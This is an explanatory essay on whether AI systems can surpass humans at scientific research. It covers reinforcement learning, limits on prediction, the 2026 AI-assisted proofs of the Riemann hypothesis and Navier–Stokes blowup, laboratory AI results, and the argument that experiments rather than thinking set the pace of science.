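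All these methods still depend on what people have written. A model can go further by attempting a problem many times while a program checks its answers. Training then makes the successful lines of reasoning more likely. This is how the self-taught version of AlphaGo became better than human players.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues found that it made models much better at solving problems on the first try. But given many tries at each problem, the original models solved more problems than the trained ones. The training seemed to have made existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones. A month later, Mingjie Liu and colleagues reported that much longer training let a model solve some problems that the original never solved, even after many tries.

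Mathematics has since provided stronger evidence. According to DeBardeleben, OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and released 372 groups of results in October 2026. Nobody had solved these problems before, so the answers can't have been in the training data. Models can therefore surpass their human sources in mathematics, but this is weaker evidence about fields where no program can check the answers.

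### New answers and new frameworks

An AI system could solve an open problem without finding a new way to think about the subject. In *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, Djajadikerta warns of "hypernormal science", in which AI makes ever better predictions within existing theories while scientists lose the ability to ask new kinds of question. He worries that training rewards a model for predicting data that people have already described in their own terms.

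One of Djajadikerta's examples is William Farr, who studied cholera deaths in Victorian London. Farr found that people on low ground died more often, and he blamed bad air collecting there. The real cause was contaminated water. An AI trained on Farr's records could have predicted the next outbreak very well, but according to Djajadikerta it couldn't have come up with the idea of a waterborne microbe, because nobody had recorded one.

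This is true of a program that only analyses the data it receives. But John Snow didn't know about the microbe either. In 1854 he suspected the water and found out which of two companies supplied the houses where people had died. One company took its water from a filthy stretch of the Thames, and there were 315 deaths per 10,000 houses it supplied. The other had moved its intake upstream, and its rate was 37. Snow succeeded because he could collect a new kind of data, and an AI agent that can request measurements could do the same.

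A model trained on ten million simulated solar systems predicted the planets' orbits accurately without learning anything like the law of gravity, but nothing in its training favored simple laws. Programs designed to search for simple equations do better. One of them, AI Feynman, recovered all 100 equations in a test based on Richard Feynman's physics lectures, while earlier software found 71. But people had already chosen the variables and cleaned the data, which is often the hard part.

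It is also difficult to score a new framework. Lorentz's theory of an invisible ether and Einstein's special relativity explained the known experiments about equally well. The minimum description length principle offers one way to choose between theories, by preferring the one with the smallest total of

(length of the theory) + (length of the data when the theory is used to describe it)

Einstein's two postulates score well on this measure because the theory is shorter and describes the data just as well. Djajadikerta objects that the "plum pudding" model of the atom was also simple, but wrong. That objection doesn't seem fatal, since new experiments would have lengthened the model's description of the data until another theory scored better. A bigger problem is that nobody can calculate these lengths for most real theories.

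*Graph-Native Reinforcement Learning Enables Traceable Scientific Hypothesis Generation through Conceptual Recombination* (Pal, Sourav and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether machines run out of new ideas. It describes a system that proposes hypotheses in materials science by building a network of connected concepts. The system's ideas were two to three times as varied as those of the models it was compared with. DeBardeleben explains that when the system ran for up to 2,000 rounds, it stopped getting further from its starting point after a few hundred. It kept adding concepts and linking distant ones, but only within a region it had already reached.

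Such a system might still discover a great deal, because many important ideas are new combinations. Darwin combined Charles Lyell's geology with Thomas Malthus's argument about competition for food. Pal and colleagues studied only one system on one kind of problem, and restarting it from a different point might have taken it to new regions. Their result is still a good reason to doubt that running the same system for longer will produce a completely new theory.

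A related worry is that AI will judge ideas by how well they agree with existing science, but it doesn't need to when it can check its work. In May 2026, for example, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how often points in a plane can be exactly the same distance apart. Experts had expected the conjecture to be true, but a proof was enough to show that it was false.

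Computers have also found things that nobody thought to look for. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram recalls searching systematically through possible axioms for logic in 2000. The simplest known system used nine operations, and his search found a single axiom with six, which he says he could never have constructed himself. But Wolfram chose what to search and recognised that the result mattered.

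None of these successes is a new framework on the scale of relativity or natural selection, so the objection still has some force. It sets a very high standard, though, since almost no human scientists have produced such a framework either. A machine could be far better than most scientists at most research without ever producing one. But it would probably have to produce one to be superhuman by the strictest comparison, which is with a whole field working for years.

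### Limits on any mind

Kelly asks why the maximum possible intelligence couldn't be ours, or only slightly above it. Logic, mathematics and physics limit every mind, and the question is whether any of these limits is close to human ability.

Some problems have no general method of solution. For example, no program can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a program H existed, someone could write a program D that runs H on D itself, then runs forever if H predicts that D will stop and stops if H predicts that it won't. H would be wrong about D, so H can't exist. Kurt Gödel had already shown that any consistent set of rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some statements that the rules can neither prove nor disprove. These results rule out a machine that can answer every mathematical question, but not one that can answer vastly more than people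 can.

The physicist Roger Penrose has argued that human understanding is not bound by Gödel's limit and may depend on physics that no computer can simulate. If he were right, people would have an ability that machines lack. Most logicians reject the argument, partly because it assumes that people can know their own reasoning is consistent.

Other problems are solvable but appear to take far too long. If a problem with *n* parts takes 2^*n* steps, a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more parts in the same time, because 2^20 is about a million. Brute force therefore can't solve every large case exactly. But Genewein and colleagues point out that such limits often concern the worst cases, and that approximate methods can do well with far less computation. Some of these limits are also unproven, and AI systems have produced candidate refutations of the exponential time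 hypothesis, a standard assumption about how hard one famous family of problems is.

Chaos limits prediction in a different way. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors keep growing. If they double every two days, the length of a useful forecast is roughly

2 days × log₂(largest acceptable error ÷ error at the start)

Measurements a thousand times more precise would extend weather forecasts by only about 20 days. Even that is optimistic, because the smallest disturbances grow faster than large ones, and meteorologists think detailed forecasts may be impossible beyond a few weeks. Chaos prevents us from predicting the weather on a particular afternoon next year, but we can still predict that July will be warmer than January. Sotala adds that a limit on prediction doesn't mean people are close to it. For decades, the useful range of weather forecasts has grown by about one day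 every ten years, mainly because of better computers, models and observations.

Wolfram argues for a broader limit, which he calls computational irreducibility. His best-known example, rule 30, is a row of black and white cells that all change together at each step. If a cell's left neighbour is white, the cell becomes black when it or its right neighbour is black. If its left neighbour is black, the cell becomes black only when it and its right neighbour are both white. Starting from a single black cell, this simple rule produces a pattern that looks largely random. Wolfram thinks many natural systems are similar, and that the only way to find out what they will do is to work through every step.

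Wolfram also trained a small neural network on 32 million examples of how a system of this sort develops. It predicted the simple parts correctly but got the complicated parts only roughly right. If Wolfram's principle is true, neither a machine nor a person can find a shortcut to the exact behaviour of such systems, though a machine could still simulate them faster than we can. He also believes that every irreducible system contains infinitely many "pockets" where shortcuts exist, and that most of science consists of finding them. A machine that thought better than we do would presumably find more of these pockets.

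Missing information may be the most important limit in practice. Genewein and colleagues describe AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable explanation of what it has observed and gives simpler ones more weight. Averaged over all computable worlds, no agent can learn from less data than AIXI. No real computer could run it, and even AIXI couldn't be sure which of two explanations was correct if both fitted everything it had observed. Farr's records fitted both bad air and bad water as the cause of cholera, so someone had to ask where each house got its water to find out which was right.

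## What AI systems have done in research so far

By December 2026, AI systems had got much further in mathematics than in laboratory science. Mathematicians don't have to collect data about the world, because the definitions contain everything needed to settle a mathematical question, and proof-checking software such as Lean can check the answer. For each result, it matters how much people helped and how we know the answer is right.

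### The Riemann hypothesis

Until November 2026 the Riemann hypothesis was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Bernhard Riemann raised it in 1859, in an eight-page paper on how many prime numbers there are below a given limit. He studied a function that starts from the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

and extends it to complex numbers. He thought it very likely that all the zeros that matter for the primes lie on one line, where the real part of *s* is 1/2. If they do, the primes are spread out very evenly. For any *x* above about 2,700, the standard formula for the number of primes below *x* is then wrong by less than

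√*x* × ln *x* ÷ 8π

There are about 2.2 × 10^18 primes below 10^20, and the formula's count is off by at most 18 billion, which is less than one part in a hundred million.

In an early attempt to prove the hypothesis with AI, Jarred Sumner, a software engineer, used Anthropic's model Claude. Claude didn't prove it but found something new about the function's zeros, which Anthropic describes as an unintended by-product. The resulting paper, from August 2026, lists Claude as its author. Claude recommended that a human number theorist check the work, and two of Anthropic's mathematicians, Ralph Furman and Levent Alpöge, did so.

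On November 20 Alpöge released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes his account of who did what. The proof builds on an argument Sergei Stepanov found in the 1960s for a simpler, related problem that uses polynomials instead of whole numbers. Stepanov's method relies on repeated zeros, which mathematicians detect by differentiating, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge was combining two ideas that worked in a toy version of the problem, and he guided Claude to the right setting for the real one. Claude then proposed a substitute for the repeated zeros, a very long chain of operations called theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another. Alpöge writes that near the finish Claude "far outpaced me".

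The claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis takes up 17 million lines of Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take a referee nearly seven years to read at 100 pages a day. Volunteers checked the code in a day, and *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) explains how. The formal statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement, not an easier one with the same name. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then checked every step. Two of these checkers have themselves been formally proved unable to accept a false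 proof.

In *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, an expert says that Alpöge's outline "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously. On the same day, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof written by a human, Alessandro Masullo. Torres notes that readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours.

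Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, thinks current AI could not have solved the problem alone, pointing out that a brilliant mathematician steered the work for months. The failed attempt earlier in the year is some evidence for this, though the model may have improved since then. Nobody has reported running the same model with the same amount of computing but without Alpöge. Claude almost certainly fell short of the strictest definition of superintelligence, under which adding people makes virtually no difference to the results. But mathematicians without AI, some of them at least as talented as Alpöge, had tried and failed for over 160 years.

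There is less reason with the Riemann hypothesis than with earlier successes to suspect that AI solves only the famous problems that happen to suit it. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, points out that for decades before the proof, people had named solving the Riemann hypothesis as a sign of dangerously capable AI. A week before the proof, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected a solution in about 2035.

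### Fluids that reach infinite speed

OpenAI's best-known result seems to have needed less mathematical guidance and far more computing. It concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which engineers use for aircraft and meteorologists use for weather. For a fluid of constant density, Newton's second law gives

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f

where u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f an outside force. (A second equation says that the fluid doesn't compress.) Viscosity tends to smooth the motion out. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smoothly can nevertheless reach infinite speed in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for the answer in 2000.

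OpenAI's agents found a fluid flow that reaches infinite speed in finite time under a smooth force. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* proves this for every positive viscosity, starting from a fluid at rest and with energy that stays bounded. It is easy to write down a flow that reaches infinite speed and rearrange the Navier–Stokes equation to find the force that would produce it, but that force usually becomes infinite too. The agents' flow is a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches into a thin strand. Its acceleration, pressure and viscosity terms become enormous, but they cancel so exactly that the remaining force stays smooth.

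OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the company's search for a proof. On September 1, staff heard rumours that two of the prize problems had been solved, and they launched groups of agents on all the open ones. Different groups got different versions of each problem. For Navier–Stokes, these included both the claim that fluids always stay smooth and the claim that they don't. Staff also set some easier problems, and nearly 100 agents solved one of them in about 50 hours, showing that a fluid with no viscosity can reach infinite speed even without an outside force. Staff then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this result. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect each group's best ideas and pass them to the others, and they switched to a better version of the model partway through. The agents found a proof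 88 hours after the start. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean and check it.

By this account, people contributed no mathematical ideas once the search was running, but they made the kinds of decision that heads of research groups make, such as which problem to back and when to share agents' work with one another.

The successful effort involved about 10,000 agents, 2.7 million messages and 130 billion tokens, or 13 million tokens per agent at about 41 a second. Epoch AI puts a person's working day at 240,000 tokens. By that measure, the agents did about 2,250 working years of thinking in under four days, although a machine's token probably represents less thinking than a person's. Executives put the cost in the millions of dollars, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), which seems cheap for a problem that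 had been open for about 90 years.

Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa originally developed the method, which uses a carefully designed force to drive the fluid, according to Scientific American. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had spent about a year extending it with Alpöge, using Claude and OpenAI's tools. On September 7 they released proofs that several simpler fluid equations allow infinite speed, Forkast reports. Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the problem after information about this work had reached the company. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck called Buckmaster's allegations "false and inflammatory". The company says that neither its staff nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, but that it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped to improve its models.

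Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the rumour probably helped, because knowing that someone has solved a problem is useful when deciding whether to spend millions of dollars on it. The result about fluids without viscosity is clearer evidence of what the agents could do themselves, because Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved only the version with an outside force. The two men took the lead again on November 20, when they announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result that needs no outside force, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. AI did much of that work too.

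### How often do models succeed?

Famous problems show what AI can do at its best, not how often it succeeds. The best evidence on that is OpenAI's October 2026 batch, the work of an unreleased model on about 4,000 open problems. Its 722 manuscripts fall into 372 groups of related results, according to DeBardeleben. If each group settled one problem, the success rate was

372 ÷ 4,000 ≈ 9%

or about one problem in eleven. Torres says that most of the results came from a single prompt, with no expert guiding the model along the way. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a version of OpenAI's chatbot that reasons for longer.

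The 9% figure is rough. Many of the proofs have Lean versions, but some of the others may contain mistakes. The rate also depends heavily on who made the list, since some problems stay open for decades because they are hard and others because nobody has tried them. Still, a mathematician who settled one in eleven open problems sent in by colleagues across many subjects, spending a few hours on each, would have no equal in history. But the model failed on about nine tenths of the list, so someone who brings it a particular problem will probably not get an answer.

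Models also raise the success rate when a program can score partial progress. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which repeatedly edits code and keeps the best versions, found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The school method takes 64, and a method from 1969 takes 49. DeBardeleben also looked at a public table of the largest known networks in which each point has a limited number of links and any two points are within a fixed number of steps of each other. By October 7, 2026, people had replaced records 192 times that year, in 80 of the table's 126 categories. He does not credit AI with all of this, because the table's history is incomplete, but the burst came just as AI systems for such searches were spreading.

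An unreleased Anthropic model disproved two hypotheses that researchers in theoretical computer science had relied on for years. The first concerns 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. A simple method takes about *n*² steps, and the hypothesis was that no method could reduce the exponent below 2. The second hypothesis was that no method could find the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network of *n* points with an exponent below 3. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), by Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, simplifies and strengthens the model's proof, giving exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995.

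The speedup is too small to notice in practice. For a billion numbers, *n*^1.9992 is only 1.6% smaller than *n*², and the new method's overheads could easily exceed that saving. But researchers had used these hypotheses to argue that many other problems have no substantially faster solution, and those arguments no longer work. People did a good deal of the work after this discovery and apparently little before it, almost the opposite of what happened with the Riemann hypothesis.

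### Results from the laboratory

The evidence from biology is a growing number of individual cases, with no equivalent of OpenAI's list of 4,000 problems and count of how many the machine solved. The individual cases are harder to interpret.

Google's Co-Scientist is a team of agents that propose biomedical hypotheses, criticise each other's proposals and rank them. Researchers have tested some of its proposals in the laboratory, and DeBardeleben notes that experts chose which ones to test. Gary Peltz, a researcher at Stanford, was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. Co-Scientist suggested three kinds of drug that affect how cells switch genes on and off, and two of them reduced scarring in small pieces of liver tissue grown from human cells. Peltz had also picked two targets himself, and drugs aimed at those did nothing. Five drugs are too few to support a firm conclusion,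 but the test could have shown that Co-Scientist's suggestions were worse than Peltz's.

In a case that drew more attention, José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had spent ten years working out how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Their experiments had shown that the DNA borrows tails from different viruses, but they hadn't published this when Co-Scientist ranked the same explanation first after two days. New Scientist later pointed out that a 2023 paper by the same group, which was available to the system, contained an important part of the answer. Co-Scientist did well to put the pieces together, but it started closer to the answer than a comparison of two days with ten years suggests.

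Robin, a system that the nonprofit FutureHouse announced in 2025, took on more of the research cycle in a search for a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. It proposed helping cells at the back of the eye clear away debris, chose drugs to test, analysed the results and suggested further experiments. People did the physical work. One of its candidates, a glaucoma drug called ripasudil, helped the cells clear debris in a dish, but nobody knows yet whether it would help patients.

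The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a protein to target in a fatal lung disease and to design a drug, rentosertib, that blocks it. Chemists and doctors did the rest of the work. In a trial reported in 2025, 71 patients took rentosertib or a placebo for 12 weeks. Those on the highest daily dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on the placebo lost an average of 20. Each group had only about 18 patients, so the true difference could be much smaller. Insilico's programs are specialised tools, closer to AlphaFold than to a general scientist.

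An experiment can also go wrong when its results are interpreted. In 2023 a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, the A-Lab, set out to make 58 inorganic compounds that computers had predicted. Its software planned the recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and other software identified the products from X-ray patterns. After 17 days the team reported 41 successes. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues reviewed the X-ray data and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. About two thirds of the supposed successes were probably known compounds whose atoms are arranged less regularly than predicted. The robots had made something in each case, but the software had misidentified it, and an experienced chemist could see this from the same data.

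### AI research

Machine-learning experiments run entirely on computers, so AI research should be easier to automate than biology, though harder than mathematics. Sakana AI's AI Scientist automates the whole process, from idea to finished paper. In 2025 the company submitted three papers written by the system to a workshop at a leading conference, with the organisers' agreement, and reviewers scored one high enough for acceptance. Workshops accept most submissions, so that is about the standard of a promising student.

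OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged by type of work from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Staff presumably hand over tasks they think an agent might be able to do, so the rate for all research tasks of that length is probably lower.

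METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks they can complete. A model with a "time horizon" of one hour succeeds half the time on tasks that take skilled people an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, compared with about one hour in March 2025. The horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold each year. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

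These two findings seem to conflict, because a model with a 27-hour horizon should rarely fail at a three-hour job, yet OpenAI's agents failed at more than half of such jobs. The difference probably comes mostly from the tasks. METR's longest tasks come with everything the model needs and have answers that a program can check, while a real research task often depends on a colleague's half-finished code or an unwritten idea of what would count as a useful result. METR's figure is therefore a better guide to what models can do with a well-specified problem, and OpenAI's result is a better guide to how much of a researcher's work they can take over.

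Agents already do a lot of that work. DeBardeleben reports that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, though he adds that more work doesn't necessarily mean proportionally more progress. Even so, the rise from 23% to 46% took only seven months.

### Proofs that nobody understands

Three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 Fields Medal-winning mathematicians signed an open letter called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding, which is what mathematicians really want, and that companies harm the subject by treating its famous problems as benchmarks. *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof* (Voss, 2026) reports that they also criticised the companies for putting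 speed ahead of verifying results, giving credit and passing on understanding.

The Riemann proof fits their description almost exactly. Mathematicians know that it is right but can't yet say why it works, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects it to take years to distil the ideas. Alpöge thinks other people will simplify it greatly, perhaps very soon. Difficult proofs are often simplified, but no earlier one was 17 million lines long.

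A proof that nobody understands is still useful. In 1976 Gary Miller described a quick test for prime numbers that is certain to work if a broader version of the Riemann hypothesis is true. Alpöge's method proves that version too, so the guarantee now holds. The economist Noah Smith, in *A golden age of science is coming* (2026), emphasizes what AI can do that groups of people cannot, which is nearly the opposite of the medallists' emphasis. The Navier–Stokes search is a good example, because nobody could have assembled 10,000 mathematicians on a Tuesday, had them share 2.7 million messages, and got the answer by Saturday.

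The two sides are partly talking about different jobs. Explaining a result to colleagues is part of research, so an AI that proves theorems without making them understandable has done only some of a mathematician's work. But the medallists haven't shown that machines are bad at explaining. The companies have put most of their effort into getting answers, and hardly anyone has measured how well a model can turn an unwieldy proof into a readable one.

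Mathematicians also disagree about whose name should go on the work. About half of new mathematics papers disclose some use of AI, according to Quanta Magazine, and the true share is probably higher. The Leiden Declaration, which thousands of mathematicians have signed, reserves credit and responsibility for humans. OpenAI signs many of its papers as a company, Anthropic lists Claude as the author, and Google DeepMind still uses its researchers' names. David Holmes, who helped write the declaration, points out that an author traditionally had the idea, wrote the text, answered questions about it and would be embarrassed by a mistake. A language model can now do the first two. To cover the other two, Hexagon, a new site for mathematics papers, requires a person to take responsibility for each paper and state how much of it they understand.

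### Which human standards has AI passed?

The table gives the highest standard in each field for which there is good evidence.

| Field | Highest standard passed | Main shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and theoretical computer science | Everything the field had managed without AI, on particular problems | People still choose most of the problems, and the hardest proof needed an expert guide |
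| AI research | Skilled professionals, on coding and optimisation tasks with clear scores | Agents fail at about half of the short tasks that researchers give them |
| Biology and medicine | Experts, on narrow jobs such as predicting protein structures | Few hypotheses have reached a fair test, and fewer have reached patients |
| Chemistry of new materials | None for research as a whole | Software misread experiments that a good chemist could interpret |

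In mathematics, there is strong evidence that AI systems are better at proving theorems than the best individual humans. No living mathematician could match OpenAI's October results across so many subjects. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) predicts that people will remember the Riemann proof as the moment when AI overtook humans in mathematics. That seems right for finding proofs but premature for mathematics as a whole, because Alpöge chose the line of attack and OpenAI's staff chose what their agents worked on.

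Even in mathematics, AI has not met the demanding definition of superintelligence, which requires a system to reliably outperform a team of tens of thousands of experts working for ten years. Mathematicians have put far less work than that into the Navier–Stokes equations, so surpassing their results is an easier test. An unreleased model that solves 9% of a list of open problems is not yet reliable enough to meet the definition.

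In biology and chemistry, there is too little evidence to judge how well AI systems do research as a whole. Co-Scientist beat one expert at choosing drugs for one disease, in one kind of tissue. A useful test would give the AI system and several groups of experts the same hundred questions, let each choose its own experiments, and have an independent laboratory run them all without knowing who chose which.

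## Whether experiments, not thinking, set the pace of science

An AI system could win that contest on all hundred questions and still have to wait while the laboratory ran the experiments. A common objection to the idea of superhuman science is therefore that a mind could be better than people at every thinking task and still advance a science only a little faster, because evidence takes time to collect.

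The objection depends on the difference between ability, which is how well a system reasons from the evidence it has, and output, which is how many correct findings a field gains in a year. Einstein finished general relativity in November 1915, but astronomers had to wait for a suitable eclipse in May 1919 to make the first convincing measurements of the Sun bending starlight, and a cleverer physicist would have had to wait for it too.

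Moderna settled the design of its Covid vaccine on 13 January 2020, about two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. US regulators authorised the vaccine 340 days later. If a machine had designed the vaccine instantly, it would have been authorised less than 1% sooner. But the design relied on years of earlier work on how to hold a coronavirus's spike protein in the right shape, and a better thinker might have shortened that work a great deal.

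### How much faster thinking can speed up a project

Amdahl's law, which explained why faster chips sped up the writing more than the whole task, also applies to research projects. The parts of a project that aren't thinking still take as long as before, which limits the overall gain. If thinking takes up half of a project's time and becomes 1,000 times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of 1 / (0.5 + 0.0005), or almost 2.

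| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 1,000 | None |

Pure mathematics is close to the bottom row. Most sciences are somewhere above it, but nobody has good figures for where each one falls. In *How scientists use Claude* (2026), Anthropic's economists try to estimate how much AI could speed up research. According to a Korean summary, PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), their model suggests that today's AI could roughly double research output in statistics and computer science. If AI did every step that isn't physical, output would rise at most 15- or 16-fold. By Amdahl's law, that ceiling implies that 6% or 7% of the work would continue at its present speed. The economists, including Benjamin Jones, who wrote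 about the "burden of knowledge", call these scenarios, not forecasts.

Amdahl's law assumes that the project stays the same. In 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson objected that people who get a faster computer usually give it a different, bigger job. A better thinker would also change a research project, mainly by skipping uninformative experiments. Suppose experiments take up half of a project's time, and better planning makes nine out of ten of them unnecessary. The maximum speedup from faster thinking then rises from 2 times to 20 times. The argument that experiments set the pace of science therefore depends on how many of the experiments scientists now run are needed.

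### What becomes scarce when thinking is cheap

DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, supposes that machines are better, faster and cheaper than people at almost any research job that needs only a computer. Laboratories now ration experts' time. In his scenario, they would have more hypotheses, code and analysis than they could use, and would have to ration other things. He calls this change the "scarcity inversion" and lists four things that would hold science back.

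- Selection is deciding which of a huge number of plausible ideas deserve a test.
- Physical access means time on instruments, along with specimens, safety reviews and everything else a measurement needs.
- Validation is working out which claims the evidence supports, and how strongly.
- Institutional choice is deciding what to fund and which risks to accept, with somebody answerable for the decision.

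DeBardeleben considers the objection that selection and validation are mostly reasoning, so capable agents should make them easy too. He replies that reasoning cannot supply a measurement nobody has made, and that authority has to come from an institution. This reply works better for physical access and institutional choice than for selection and validation. A superhuman scientist should be very good at selection, and would find validation hard mainly when that required new measurements.

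Another difference is that people can change institutional limits but not physical ones, such as how fast cells divide. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mentions that US regulators met to consider Pfizer's Covid vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the rules require 15 days' public notice of such meetings. A government that wanted faster science could shorten the notice period.

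### More ideas than scientists can test

There are already signs of this shift. For *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 44% thought their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the previous two years.

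Gamble (2026) reports in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* that nearly a quarter of these scientists said physical experiments or data collection held them back, rising to about a third in the physical sciences and engineering. Checking the AI's work also takes time, and 46% of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of the savings on it. For someone who saves seven hours, that is more than an hour and three quarters.

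The survey recruited scientists through online panels, so it may include too many frequent AI users. It also didn't examine whether the untested hypotheses were any good. And a growing backlog doesn't show that science has failed to speed up, because a laboratory that ran as many experiments as before, but on much better ideas, would make more discoveries even while its backlog grew.

*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) surveyed academics enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers, and 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. Their most common reason was that research tasks would take less time, which is the kind of gain that Amdahl's law limits.

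### Diminishing returns

Science may also be getting harder as it advances. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared the amount of research in several fields with the progress it produced. The number of transistors on a computer chip had doubled about every two years for decades, but keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They found that research on crops and medicine was also producing less progress for the same effort. In the US economy as a whole, research effort had grown more than twentyfold since the 1930s without making productivity grow any faster.

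How much this matters for AI depends on why ideas are getting harder to find. If each new idea takes more thinking than the last, abundant AI thinking is what science needs. If each one takes a bigger machine or a longer trial, AI thinking helps much less. Chips have required both more thinking and more expensive equipment, including factories that now cost many billions of dollars. The finding also depends on measuring progress in percentages. Each doubling now adds billions of transistors to a chip, compared with a few thousand in the early 1970s.

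In a 2025 paper on "intelligence saturation", Konrad Kording and Ioana Marinescu of the University of Pennsylvania divide the economy into physical work, which changes the world, and intelligence, which makes that work more effective. In their model the two complement each other, so the benefit of extra intelligence levels off if the physical side stays the same. One of the simplest formulas that behaves this way is a slightly different form of Amdahl's law. With that formula, if physical work has a weight of 0.3 and stays fixed, output can never exceed 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3, times its starting level, however much intelligence is available.

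Their model concerns the whole economy, but it also applies to a laboratory. A hundred brilliant chemists who share one set of glassware will soon have to wait for each other to finish using it. But they can also think of experiments that need less glassware, and the saturation result holds only if there is a limit to how much they can reduce that need.

### Learning more from each experiment

Choosing experiments well can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose one of 1,000 ingredients in a mixture is poisoning cells, and a toxicologist has to find it. Testing them one at a time takes about 500 tests on average. If the toxicologist instead tests half of the ingredients together, then half of whichever group contains the poison, and so on, ten tests are enough, because 2^10 is 1,024. Thinking alone has produced a fiftyfold reduction. But no one can guarantee finding the poison with fewer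 than ten yes-or-no tests, since nine tests have only 512 possible combinations of results. A cleverer colleague could not improve on this method without some other reason to suspect certain ingredients.

Scientists also miss things in data they already have. In 2001 an Australian telescope recorded an intense burst of radio waves from far outside our galaxy that lasted less than five milliseconds. Nobody noticed it for almost six years. Duncan Lorimer and colleagues reported it in 2007, and it started a new field of astronomy. An AI system could search every archive for oddities like this, but it would still be limited to what somebody had decided to measure, and many laboratories never keep the results of failed experiments.

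Simulation can replace some experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratories would have needed 80 years to produce as many protein structures as AlphaFold predicted in one year. Nobody was about to study most of those proteins, so the saving in useful work was much smaller. AlphaFold also learned from well over 100,000 structures that people had worked out in laboratories over about half a century. Simulation seems to work better in fields that already have a lot of good data than in new ones.

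A lack of experiments can limit how capable an AI system becomes, as well as how much it produces. Zitnik (2026) points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that mathematical programs can check each attempt at almost no cost, while a biomedical test is slow and expensive and settles only part of the question. If a system has to learn good judgement about experiments from their results, slow experiments will slow its learning.

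### Robots and parallel experiments

Laboratories can also run more experiments. In 2020 Andrew Cooper's group at the University of Liverpool described a robot that moved around an ordinary chemistry laboratory and used the same equipment as the human researchers. In eight days it ran 688 experiments and found a mixture that was six times as good as the starting one at using light to make hydrogen from water. A simple search program chose each experiment, so a better thinker might have needed fewer.

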